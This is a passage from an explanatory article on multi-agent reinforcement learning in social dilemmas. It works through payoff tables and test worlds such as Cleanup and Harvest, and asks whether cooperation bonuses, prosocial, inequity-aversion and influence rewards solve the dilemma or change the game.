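# Influence rewards, conventions and gifts in multi-agent social dilemmas, and how they change the game

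## Social dilemmas and why ordinary learning agents defect

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, yet all players are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. Overfishing and arms races are common examples. Researchers also use such games to test multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Agents that each learn to raise their own reward tend to end up defecting. Several methods get them to cooperate, but researchers disagree about whether those methods solve the dilemma or replace it with an easier game. That disagreement depends on details of the games, so this section describes the games first.

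### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets a reward of 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting is better in either case, but if both players defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have got by both cooperating.

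Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Calling an outcome an equilibrium means only that it is stable in this sense.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives the general conditions for two players. R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for exploiting a cooperator and S for being exploited. The game is a social dilemma when R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R (greed) and P > S (fear) holds. The payoffs above satisfy all of these. The third condition, here 6 > 5, makes steady cooperation better than taking turns exploiting each other. This definition is slightly wider than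 the one in the opening sentence because it includes games such as Stag Hunt, where fear is the only reason to defect and defecting is the better choice only if the other player defects too.

The structure carries over to larger groups. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which a player always gets 1 point more by defecting, plus 2 points for each other player who cooperates. With five players, each gets 7 points more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, but each can still gain 1 point by defecting.

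Now suppose the same two players meet repeatedly and remember past moves. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward in the next round counts relative to one now. One player uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A single defection against this player gains 2 now (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3), so it increases the defector's total discounted reward only if 2 is more than 3γ. Defecting forever gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, which increases the total only if γ is below one half. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium and cooperate forever if γ is above two thirds.

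Repetition adds good equilibria, but unconditional defection remains an equilibrium at any γ, because cooperating with someone who always defects only lowers a player's payoff from 1 to 0. As Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, many Nash equilibria are also the worst outcomes for the group in general-sum games, where the players' interests are neither fully aligned nor fully opposed. Which equilibrium a pair of learners reaches depends on how they learn.

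### Markov games

A player of the prisoner's dilemma has two moves, and everyone knows which is which. A fishing fleet has no "cooperate" button. The standard model for richer settings is the Markov game, which has these parts:

- **Players.** The grid worlds Cleanup and Harvest, described below, have five.
- **States.** A state is a full description of the world at one moment, such as the position of every agent and every apple.
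- **Observations.** An observation function fixes what each player sees of the state. Under partial observation this is less than everything. In Cleanup and Harvest an agent sees a window of 15 by 15 cells around itself.
- **Actions.** Each player has a set of them, typically stepping, turning and firing some kind of beam.
- **Transition rules.** Given the state and everybody's actions, these fix the probability of each possible next state.
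- **Reward functions.** There is one per player, and a player's reward may depend on what the others do.

A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into probabilities for its actions. The agent aims to maximise its expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where each r is the reward at one step. Extrinsic reward is the reward that comes from the game itself, and the collective return is the sum of all agents' extrinsic rewards over an episode. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a special case of this setup, with a single state that both players fully observe.

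Leibo and colleagues define the dilemma in such a game in terms of policies. A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game together with one set of policies that count as cooperating and another that count as defecting. To test a game, one plays policies from the two sets against each other and enters the average returns in a two-by-two table. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the table satisfies the inequalities above.

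In their game Gathering, for example, two players collect apples, and each can remove the other from the game for a while by hitting it twice with a beam. The researchers measured how often each policy fired the beam and treated the aggressive policies as defectors and the peaceful ones as cooperators. Cooperativeness comes in degrees, so these labels depend on the choice of thresholds, and some policies fall between them.

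### How naive learners come to defect

Most of the agents in this literature learn by policy gradient. The policy has adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. After the agent plays, the algorithm compares the return that followed each action with the expected return. It then changes the parameters slightly to make actions with better-than-expected results more probable and the rest less probable. Over many games, these changes move the parameters in the direction that increases the agent's own expected return.

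*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls an agent a naive learner if it only follows the gradient of its own return. At each step, agent 1 adds to its parameters θ₁ a small multiple of the gradient of its return V₁(θ₁, θ₂) with respect to θ₁ alone. This update treats the other agent's parameters θ₂ as fixed, although they are changing by the same rule.

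The one-shot game is enough to show where this leads. Let player 1 cooperate with probability p and player 2 with probability q. From the table, player 1's expected payoff is

V₁ = 1 + 4q − p − pq.

The slope in p is −(1 + q), which is negative for every possible q, so player 1 always does better by cooperating less. The same holds for player 2. If both start at one half, each expects 2.25. If player 1 alone drops to 0.4, it gains 0.15 and player 2 loses 0.35. But if both drop to 0.4, each expects 2.04. Both keep cooperating less because each step improves a player's own payoff given what the other is doing at the time, and eventually each gets a payoff of 1.

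In the repeated game, the learner's policy can depend on the last round, so it can represent tit-for-tat, but learning to play it is difficult. At the start, the partner responds at random, so cooperating does not, on average, increase the learner's reward in later rounds. The gradient therefore favors defection, as in the one-shot game. Reciprocity benefits the learner mainly by changing what the partner later learns, and a naive update leaves that effect out.

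Naive learners also defect in experiments. Foerster and colleagues ran 50 training runs in the infinitely repeated game, using exact gradients to rule out sampling noise as the cause, and the naive learners ended in mutual defection. Khan and colleagues found the same in a long but finite version. Their payoffs range from 0 for exploiting a cooperator to −3 for being exploited, and naive pairs settled at −2 each, the payoff for mutual defection.

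Grid worlds add a second difficulty, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) call temporal credit assignment in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. An agent benefits immediately from defecting, but the damage comes much later and is mixed with the effects of everyone's other actions. The paper's standard agents did not reach a socially good outcome in either Cleanup or Harvest.

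Naive learners do not always defect. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues saw fairly peaceful policies when apples were plentiful and aggressive ones when they were scarce. More patient agents, those with a higher γ, defected more readily, which is the opposite of what tit-for-tat would suggest. This is probably because the benefit of shooting a rival comes only later, through the apples the rival leaves behind. Larger neural networks also made agents more aggressive in Gathering, since aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, where two wolves hunt together, cooperating was harder to learn, and larger networks made agents more cooperative. Whether agents defect therefore depends on how hard each behaviour is to learn as well as on its rewards, but a payoff table shows only the rewards.

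Learners also do not reliably find a good equilibrium when even a single round of the game has one. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, trained independent learners on eight versions of a small Stag Hunt grid. Agents earned a reward of 25 each for hunting together and 2 for foraging. In three of the versions, all with a stag that moved at random, the pair's combined reward rarely rose above 4, although 50 was available.

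### Four test worlds

**Cleanup** is a public goods problem, in which someone has to give up reward to provide something that everyone shares. Apples grow in a field and are worth 1 each. A separate river fills with waste, and the more waste it holds, the fewer apples grow. In Hughes and colleagues' version, waste appears with probability 0.5 per step until it covers 40 per cent of the river, at which point no apples grow. Episodes start in that condition. Agents can clear waste with a beam, but cleaning earns no reward, and an agent at the river can't collect apples.

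Cooperating in Cleanup means doing a fair share of the cleaning over an episode. Firing the cleaning beam helps only if it hits waste, and walking to the river takes the same movement actions as walking anywhere else. Eating apples is not in itself defection, because five agents who all cleaned all the time would score zero. In some of the successful groups that Hughes and colleagues trained with an added penalty for out-earning the others, two of the five agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste.

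**Harvest** is a commons problem, in which agents are tempted to take too much of a shared stock. Apples are again worth 1, and an apple regrows only if others remain within a distance of two cells. The chance of regrowth per step is 0.05 with three or more apples in that range, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none, so a patch that the agents strip bare stays empty for the rest of the 1,000 steps. A new apple therefore takes about 20 steps to appear in a dense patch and about 200 near a single remaining apple.

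A cooperator in Harvest picks apples from dense patches but leaves the last few in a thin one. Taking an apple is harmless in a dense patch but ruinous in a thin one, so much of cooperating here consists of not picking apples where few remain.

Both games also give agents a fining beam, so punishment is part of the original game. Using the beam reduces the user's reward by 1, and a hit reduces the target's by 50. To check that the two games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues had to create cooperators and defectors artificially, by removing some agents' ability to clean in Cleanup and barring some agents from picking in sparse areas in Harvest. They then plotted the reward one more cooperator or defector would earn against the number of other cooperators, and the curves had the shape of a social dilemma.

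**The Coin Game** is a smaller game in which two players, one blue and one orange, move around a grid whose edges wrap around and pick up blue and orange coins. A player gets +1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player gets −2. If both players take whichever coin is nearest, half the coins each collects are the other's colour, and the expected reward is 0. Players cooperate by collecting only their own colour. A pick-up is easy to label as cooperation or defection, more so than any action in Harvest, but most actions are moves, and a move is neither until it leads to a coin.

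Khan and colleagues' naive pairs averaged 0.47 and 0.26 per episode, close to the result of collecting coins indiscriminately. They consider the game a poor test of long-run behaviour, partly because the current position often reveals what just happened, so an agent without memory can retaliate. For example, two players and a coin on one square usually means that somebody has defected. A skilled agent can also take every coin before a beginner reaches one, which keeps the beginner from learning anything.

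**Prisoner's dilemma in the Matrix** comes from Melting Pot, a suite of more than 50 multi-agent worlds that Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) describe in *Melting Pot 2.0*. Agents walk around a grid and collect Cooperate and Defect tokens. When one agent hits another with an interaction beam, the two play a round of the prisoner's dilemma, and the mix of tokens each one carries is its strategy. An agent with one Cooperate token and three Defect tokens cooperates with probability one quarter. With the payoffs above, it would earn 4.5 on average against a partner carrying only Cooperate tokens, and the partner would earn 0.75. Agents see their own inventory but not the other's, as *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) specifies for the first version of the suite.

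No single pick-up decides which strategy an agent plays. In the repeated Melting Pot version, each agent starts with one token of each kind, and *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), a study of language-model agents in these worlds, recommends collecting at least six of one colour to play a strategy strongly. Collecting six gives a seven-eighths probability of playing that strategy, and collecting two gives three quarters. Taking Defect tokens can even help cooperation, because it leaves only Cooperate tokens for the partner to find. One of the agents that Khan and colleagues trained did this.

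Their own version is easier in some respects. The grid is 8 by 8 instead of 23 by 15, it has no walls, and agents start with nothing, so one token is enough for a pure strategy. They also made the token positions random. Two naive learners picked Cooperate tokens only about a tenth of the time and scored 5.56 points each per episode. When an opponent-shaping agent replaced one of them, both players scored above 21.

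The best-known remedies add something to the learning process or to the game. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) give agents an intrinsic reward, on top of the extrinsic one, for influencing what others do. Other researchers reward agents for adhering to others' behaviour, rely on social conventions, or let agents give each other rewards as gifts. Critics, including Khan and colleagues, argue that all of these methods change the game the agents were supposed to solve.

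## What it means to change the game

Khan and colleagues write in their introduction that the methods which avoid unconditional defection in large environments rely heavily on reward shaping, which means changing an agent's reward to steer what it learns. They object that reward shaping "blurs the line between the problem setting ("social dilemma") and the method". In their discussion of related work, they grant that these methods can reach desirable outcomes, but object that the methods "change the agent's objectives and alter the dynamics of the underlying game".

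Khan and colleagues cite four works for the sentence in the introduction, namely the influence paper by Jaques and colleagues, a 2020 paper on conventions by Köster and colleagues, Lupu and Precup's 2020 paper on gifting, and a 2022 paper on adherence by Yuan and colleagues. In the related-work passage, they cite the same four and add a 2022 paper by Bakhtin and colleagues on a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, which they group with the influence paper. They also criticize the methods for needing "hand-crafted" notions of adherence, influence and so on, so that a person has to decide beforehand what to reward. They do not say what each of the five works changes.

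In the formal definition that Khan and colleagues use, an agent's "objective" is its reward function together with its discount factor, while "dynamics" would normally mean the transition rules. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that giving an agent extra reward does not change the states, transition rules or actions. Read literally, then, a method that only adds an intrinsic reward changes the objectives but not the dynamics, whereas gifting also gives the agents a new action. Khan and colleagues may be using "dynamics" more loosely, to mean the way incentives push agents while they learn. In that sense, any extra reward that works changes the dynamics.

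A researcher who can change the payoffs can make any dilemma disappear, so a good score in the changed game is weak evidence that the agents could cope with the original one.

### Where a method can intervene

Formally, a game is a list of parts that does not include a learning algorithm. Changing any of these parts produces a modified game.

| What the method changes | Example | Modified game? |
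|---|---|---|
| The reward learned from | A bonus for cooperating | Yes, though some changes leave the equilibria as they were |
| The available actions | An action that passes reward to another agent | Yes |
| The observations | Showing each agent what the others have earned | Yes |
| The rules or their enforcement | Stopping agents from picking the last apples in a patch | Yes |
| The learning rule alone | Anticipating how the other agent will learn | No |

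Players' observations can determine whether cooperation is stable. Tit-for-tat works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because each player sees, or can infer from its payoff, what the other did last. Without this information, neither player could respond to the other's defection, and defecting in every round would be the only equilibrium.

Khan and colleagues themselves changed what agents observe. To help beginners in the Coin Game learn against a skilled opponent, they switched to a view centred on the agent and used a 3 by 3 grid instead of the original 5 by 5. By the formal definition, this is a modified Coin Game, but the payoffs for taking each kind of coin stayed the same, and players were still tempted to take each other's coins. A modification matters to the objection when it removes or weakens the conflict between private and collective interest, and many modifications do neither.

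Changing only the learning rule, by contrast, leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, because they depend on the game and not on how the agents learn. A researcher can alter the learning step size, the amount of exploration or the starting parameters, or make an agent account for its partner's learning. These changes can affect only which equilibrium the agents reach, if they reach any. Opponent shaping, including Khan and colleagues' algorithm Shaper, is meant to work this way.

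The discount factor, γ, is hard to classify. Programmers usually set it with the learning algorithm's other settings, but Khan and colleagues list it as part of the game. Their classification makes sense because two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium only if γ is above two thirds, so raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 creates a cooperative equilibrium.

### A bonus for cooperating

The simplest reward change is to pay an agent a bonus b every time it cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agents then learn from these numbers:

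| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + b, 3 + b | b, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, b | 1, 1 |

With b below 1, defecting is still better whatever the other player does. With b between 1 and 2, a player does better by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. This game is Chicken, which still counts as a social dilemma because the greed condition holds. With b above 2, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, so the dilemma is gone.

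Suppose two naive learners cooperate with probabilities p and q. The slope of player 1's expected reward in p is now b − 1 − q. With b = 2.5 the slope is positive for every q, so both players learn to always cooperate. Counting only the original payoffs, each then earns 3 per round, compared with 1 without the bonus, and the collective return rises from 2 to 6. A researcher who measured only the collective return would conclude that the bonus was a complete success.

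But suppose one of these agents meets a defector under the original payoffs. The agent cooperates and earns 0, while the defector earns 5. If the agent had defected, it would have earned 1. It had no reason to learn to defect in training, because the bonus made cooperating with a defector worth 2.5. It learned to cooperate unconditionally, which is a bad strategy in the original game against self-interested opponents.

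The cooperation also does not survive further training without the bonus. If the researcher removes it, the slope returns to −(1 + q) and both agents start to cooperate less. Fading the bonus out slowly does not help. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a method called PIES that lowers the weight of a shaping reward step by step to zero, so that a single learner ends up pursuing the original reward. In the dilemma, the original reward favors defection. Defecting against a cooperator becomes profitable when the bonus falls below 2, and defecting against anyone does when it falls below 1.

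### Rewards that leave the equilibria alone

Some reward changes are provably harmless in this respect, and they make a useful benchmark for the rest. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to the reward leave a single agent's optimal policy optimal. Rescaling all rewards by a positive factor does. Beyond that, a designer may choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called the potential, and pay the agent

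F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever it moves from state s to state s′. Their paper also contains a converse. Any other kind of extra reward may lead the agent to a policy that is suboptimal in the original problem, unless one assumes something further about the environment.

"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" traced several known failures of reward shaping to rewards that are not based on a potential. An agent that gets a bonus each time it enters a certain state may earn more by going in circles than by finishing the task. With a potential, the agent gains the bonus when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves.

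The proof is short. Over a whole run, the discounted payments are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every term except −Φ(s₀) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Shaping therefore lowers the agent's total by Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so this reduction is the same for all its policies, and the best one remains the best.

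Devlin and Kudenko extended this to several agents. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping again lowers the return of each of the remaining agent's policies by the same amount, so its best responses don't change. The Nash equilibria therefore stay the same however many agents receive shaping rewards. Devlin and Kudenko argue that this also holds under partial observation if the potential depends on what the agent observes.

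*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds the converse for games: if a shaping reward does not have the potential-based form, there may be a game whose equilibria it changes. This result concerns guarantees across all games, so a reward without that form can still leave the equilibria of a particular game unchanged. For example, a bonus of 0.5 for cooperating leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium of the one-shot dilemma.

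A potential changes when a player receives the added rewards and penalties, but their discounted total from a given state is the same whatever the player does. Suppose that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma the state is the pair of moves in the last round, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential is 10 for mutual cooperation and 0 for every other state. Arriving at mutual cooperation then adds 9 to a player's reward, staying there subtracts 1 per round, and leaving subtracts 10. A player who is in mutual cooperation and looks only one round ahead now prefers to cooperate, because cooperating gives 3 − 1 = 2 and defecting gives 5 − 10 = −5. Over the long run, however, staying forever subtracts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, the same as leaving at once.

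Potential-based shaping adds a constant to a learner's discounted return, which does not change the gradient, so it has no effect on a learner that follows the exact gradient. The naive learners that Foerster and colleagues trained with exact gradients would still have defected with this shaping. Real agents learn from samples and rough estimates of future reward, so the timing of a reward can greatly affect their learning.

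#### How the agents can still end up somewhere else

Devlin and Kudenko used a small two-agent game to show how much changing the game can matter. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe branch, worth 9, or to a state where both agents must choose between two actions. Choosing the same action is worth 10, and choosing different actions is worth −10. The game has three equilibria: the first agent takes the safe branch, both agents choose the first action, or both choose the second.

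Pairs of ordinary Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of the value of each action in each state, reached the best outcome in 72 per cent of 100 repetitions. With a potential that favoured matching, they reached it every time. With a potential that was highest for mismatching, they never reached it, but they settled on the safe branch rather than on mismatching, because mismatching is not an equilibrium. Agents trained for comparison with plain bonuses for entering certain states, including 30 for the mismatch, learned to mismatch, which scores −10 in the original game.

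Potential-based shaping changes how agents explore. Devlin and Kudenko proved that a Q-learner with this shaping behaves exactly like one without it whose initial value estimates are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. The potential works like a set of prior beliefs about which states are good. A single agent with poor prior beliefs takes longer to find its optimal policy but eventually finds it. When several agents learn at once, what one agent tries early on changes what the others experience, so the group may settle on a different equilibrium if there are several.

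These proofs assume a fixed potential. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012) identifies this as a limitation, and later researchers rely on Devlin and Kudenko's work in that paper when the potential changes during learning. *MARS-RA* (2026), a method for dividing credit among cooperating embodied agents, relies on it because its scores for each agent's contribution change during training. *MARS-RA* also cites a 2015 result by Harutyunyan and colleagues that arbitrary rewards can be rewritten as changing potentials. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* converts complicated intrinsic rewards into potential-based form for a similar purpose.

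Rewriting the influence reward, or any other, as a potential is not an easy answer to Khan and colleagues, because it preserves the bad equilibria along with the good. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has only a bad one, mutual defection. With a single state, F is the same whether an agent cooperates or defects, so no reward of this kind can make mutual cooperation stable there. Any reward that does so has changed the equilibria, and therefore the game in the sense that matters. In the repeated dilemma, cooperative equilibria already exist, and shaping can help agents find them. Devlin and Kudenko cite a 2008 study by Babes and colleagues in which a shaped agent led an unshaped one to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

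### Prosocial rewards

The plainest reward change in the literature makes an agent care about its partner's reward as well as its own. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define the utility of such an agent as

Uᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ

where Rᵢ is its own extrinsic reward, Rⱼ is its partner's, and α sets the weight. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 0.5 it weighs both rewards equally.

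In the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, this has much the same effect as the bonus. Against a cooperator, an agent with α = 0.5 values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 2.5. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 2.5 and defecting at 1. It cooperates in both cases, as does any agent with α above 0.4. If its partner is selfish, it earns 0 and the partner earns 5. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a prosocial agent may be exploited in a social dilemma.

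Their own subject is Stag Hunt, where the prospects for cooperation are better. Hunting together and foraging separately are both equilibria, and which one the learners reach depends on how confident each player is that the other will hunt. In a version where the payoffs are 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging and −2 for hunting alone, a selfish player hunts only if it thinks its partner is more than 75 per cent likely to hunt. For a player with α = 0.5, which also counts its partner's payoff, the threshold drops to 37.5 per cent.

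Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in any two-player Stag Hunt of this kind, raising either player's α widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting. They also prove that if either player's α is high enough, the pair ends up hunting from any starting beliefs short of certainty. In their experiments with the two-player payoff table, making one agent prosocial was almost as good as making both prosocial.

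Larger games gave mixed results. Among five agents in a star-shaped network, making the central agent prosocial made it much more likely that everyone would hunt, but one prosocial agent had little effect when every agent played every other. In a five-player game where the lowest effort any player makes determines whether a joint project succeeds, the players still coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial. In a grid world where a stag chases the nearest agent, a single prosocial agent made little difference, because the agent being chased tended to meet the stag alone and learned to avoid it.

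In Stag Hunt, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, hunting together is an equilibrium under the original rewards. Once both players hunt, even a purely selfish player would have no reason to stop, and the prosocial agent earns more extrinsic reward than it would have earned by foraging. The added reward could then be removed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same formula has to stay in place because cooperation collapses without it.

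### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues took their reward change from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, who proposed that people dislike unequal outcomes. With N players, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over all the other players j. The α term is a penalty for having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and the β term is a penalty for having more, which they compare to guilt. (The α here has nothing to do with the one in the prosocial formula.)

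In the one-shot dilemma, exploiting a cooperator is now worth 5 − 5β, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation if β is above 0.4. Being exploited is worth −5α, so the player still prefers to defect against a defector. Strong guilt therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. The bonus and the prosocial reward change the game more, because at full strength they make cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does.

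In a grid world the players earn their rewards at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals that fade over time. At each step an agent's total is γλ times its previous total plus its new reward, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. They got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. The guilt weight β is small, but the penalty recurs at every step until the lead has faded. If γλ were 0.95, an agent one apple ahead of everyone else would lose 0.05 at first and about 1 in total, which equals the reward for the apple. The agents could also see everyone's running total, so the method changes the observations as well as the rewards.

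In Cleanup, guilt raised the collective return, while envy brought no improvement. In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped a lot, because envious agents used the fining beam on those who picked too much. One envious agent among five was enough, but the group lost a great deal of reward to fines.

Khan and colleagues' objection applies less to the group with a single envious agent than to the guilty groups in Cleanup. The envious agent's own reward is different, but the other four agents learn from the original rewards, under the original rules, and they restrain themselves because of fines that any player could have imposed all along. Those four are still playing the game the researchers first specified. In Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues note that nearly the whole group must have the guilt term for cooperation to emerge, and they call the guilty agents "quite exploitable".

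When Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequity-aversion penalties, the benefit disappeared. They conclude that inequity aversion works largely as an early warning, because it penalizes overpicking or free-riding as it happens. An extra reward can thus help by making a distant consequence easier to learn about, whether or not it makes selfishness less profitable. The experiment does not fully separate the two effects, because a penalty that arrives on time still lowers the payoff from defecting.

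Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that inequity aversion works by "changing the effective payoff structure experienced by agents". One of their aims is to explain human cooperation, and for that purpose the extra reward terms are a hypothesis about what the players care about. In laboratory experiments where one person decides how to split a sum with a stranger, most people give away between 10 and 50 per cent, although a selfish player would give nothing. If people do dislike inequality, the original payoffs leave out part of what matters to them. This justification does not apply to agents whose owners want only extrinsic reward.

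They also write that training every agent on the group's total reward "assumes away the problem of emergent altruism". Khan and colleagues later made a similar point about a wider set of methods.

### When is it legitimate to change the rewards?

One general reply to the objection is that a training reward need not equal the goal it serves. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) makes this case for single agents. It distinguishes between the reward that trains an agent and the fitness function used to judge the agent's whole history. It defines the optimal reward function as the one that produces the highest expected fitness when a given agent learns from it across a range of environments.

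One experiment tested the idea in a 6 by 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The experiment compared 3,240 reward functions over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, and many of them led to higher fitness than the best reward based on hunger alone. The best one made the reward for being both hungry and thirsty slightly lower, by 0.04, than the reward for being only hungry. A much larger penalty for thirst reduced fitness because it led the agent to prioritize drinking at the expense of eating.

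So a designer can reasonably train an agent on a reward that differs from the one that counts, as long as the final judgement uses the one that counts. In these experiments, though, the agent was alone and its food did not respond to how it had been trained, whereas the other players in a social dilemma do respond. The designer therefore has to judge the agent by its original payoffs against the players it will meet. A prosocial agent in Stag Hunt can pass this test with a partner that learns, but an agent trained on the cooperation bonus fails it against any defector.

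The other general reply comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that self-interested people produce a good result. In mechanism design, changing the game is the purpose. A government that faces overfishing sets quotas and fines boats that exceed them, rather than waiting for the fleets to find a better equilibrium, and people generally accept this as a way to solve the original problem.

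This reply holds if somebody can change the real incentives and pay for the change. The cooperation bonus would cost more than the players gain from cooperating. Moving two players from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises their combined payoff by 4 per round, but a bonus large enough to make cooperation dominant must be more than 2 per player, or more than 4 in all. A fine of more than 2 for defecting creates the same incentive and costs nothing while everyone cooperates, but it requires an authority that can detect defection and collect the money. An intrinsic reward avoids these difficulties because it is only a number inside a training program. For the same reason, it gives no incentive to an agent that somebody else has trained.

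The strength of either reply therefore depends on who controls the agents. A company that runs every robot in a warehouse can give them whatever rewards it likes and judge the result by the collective return. It still has a hard learning problem, because training each agent on the group's total often fails. Hughes and colleagues note that agents can become lazy when they share in rewards that others earned. But the company has no conflict of interest to resolve, and the objection to calling its success a solved social dilemma is mostly about terminology. A regulator or marketplace operator, by contrast, can use mechanism design to change rules and payments, but it can't build intrinsic rewards such as guilt into other people's software.

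The objection is strongest when each agent has its own owner and no one can change the rules. An owner may then control only the reward its own agent learns from. Suppose two owners each decide whether to train with a cooperation bonus above 2, and each cares only about the original payoffs. If both use the bonus, their agents cooperate and each owner gets 3. If only one uses it, that owner gets 0 and the other gets 5. If neither uses it, each gets 1. The owners' choice of reward is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as their agents' original game.

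## Rewarding influence over other agents

Jaques and colleagues reward an agent for changing what other agents do. They wanted a reward that works in any game and, unlike inequity aversion, does not require agents to see each other's rewards. Khan and colleagues still classify the method as hand-crafted.

### The formula

At every step, agent k learns from the reward

r = αe + βc

where e is its extrinsic reward, c is its influence reward, and α and β are weights. Suppose a second agent, j, chooses its action after seeing k's. The algorithm computes c in four steps:

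1. It takes j's conditional policy p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ), the probability of each of j's actions given what k did and what j observes.
2. It replaces k's action with counterfactual ones, meaning actions k could have taken instead, and works out j's policy for each. Everything else stays as it was, including j's memory.
3. It averages these policies, weighting each by the probability of k taking that action. The result is j's marginal policy p(aⱼ | sⱼ), which describes how j would behave if it ignored k.
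4. It measures how far the conditional policy is from the marginal one. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over j's actions of p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) · ln[p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) / p(aⱼ | sⱼ)].

The divergence is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. If there are several other agents, c is the sum of the divergences for all of them.

For example, let k choose either of two actions with probability 0.5. After the first action, j does X with probability 0.9, and after the second with probability 0.3. The marginal probability of X is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the influence rewards are

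first action: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226

second action: 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) ≈ 0.184

The two rewards average about 0.205 nats (the unit of information used with natural logarithms). This is also the mutual information between the agents' actions, a standard measure of how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. Jaques and colleagues prove that the average influence reward equals the mutual information in general, so an agent that raises its average reward makes its actions and the other agent's more dependent on each other. They expected this to produce coordinated behaviour. They also expected it to make learning less noisy, because part of the variation in other agents' actions would now follow from the agent's own actions.

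### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for anyone's welfare. The rewards in the example would be 0.226 and 0.184 whether X stands for cooperating or defecting. If X is defecting, agent k gets a slightly larger reward for the action that makes its partner more likely to defect.

The formula also gives rarer actions larger rewards. If k takes the first action 90 per cent of the time, the marginal probability of X rises to 0.84. The first action then earns only 0.015 nats, while the second earns 0.724. If k always takes the first action, the marginal and conditional policies are identical, so k earns nothing.

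In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, k's move completely determines a tit-for-tat partner's next move, but k's influence reward is zero if it cooperates in every round. If k instead picks its move at random with equal odds, its influence reward is 0.693 nats per round, the maximum for two moves, and its average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25. With α = 1, random play therefore earns a higher total reward than steady cooperation when β is above about 1.1.

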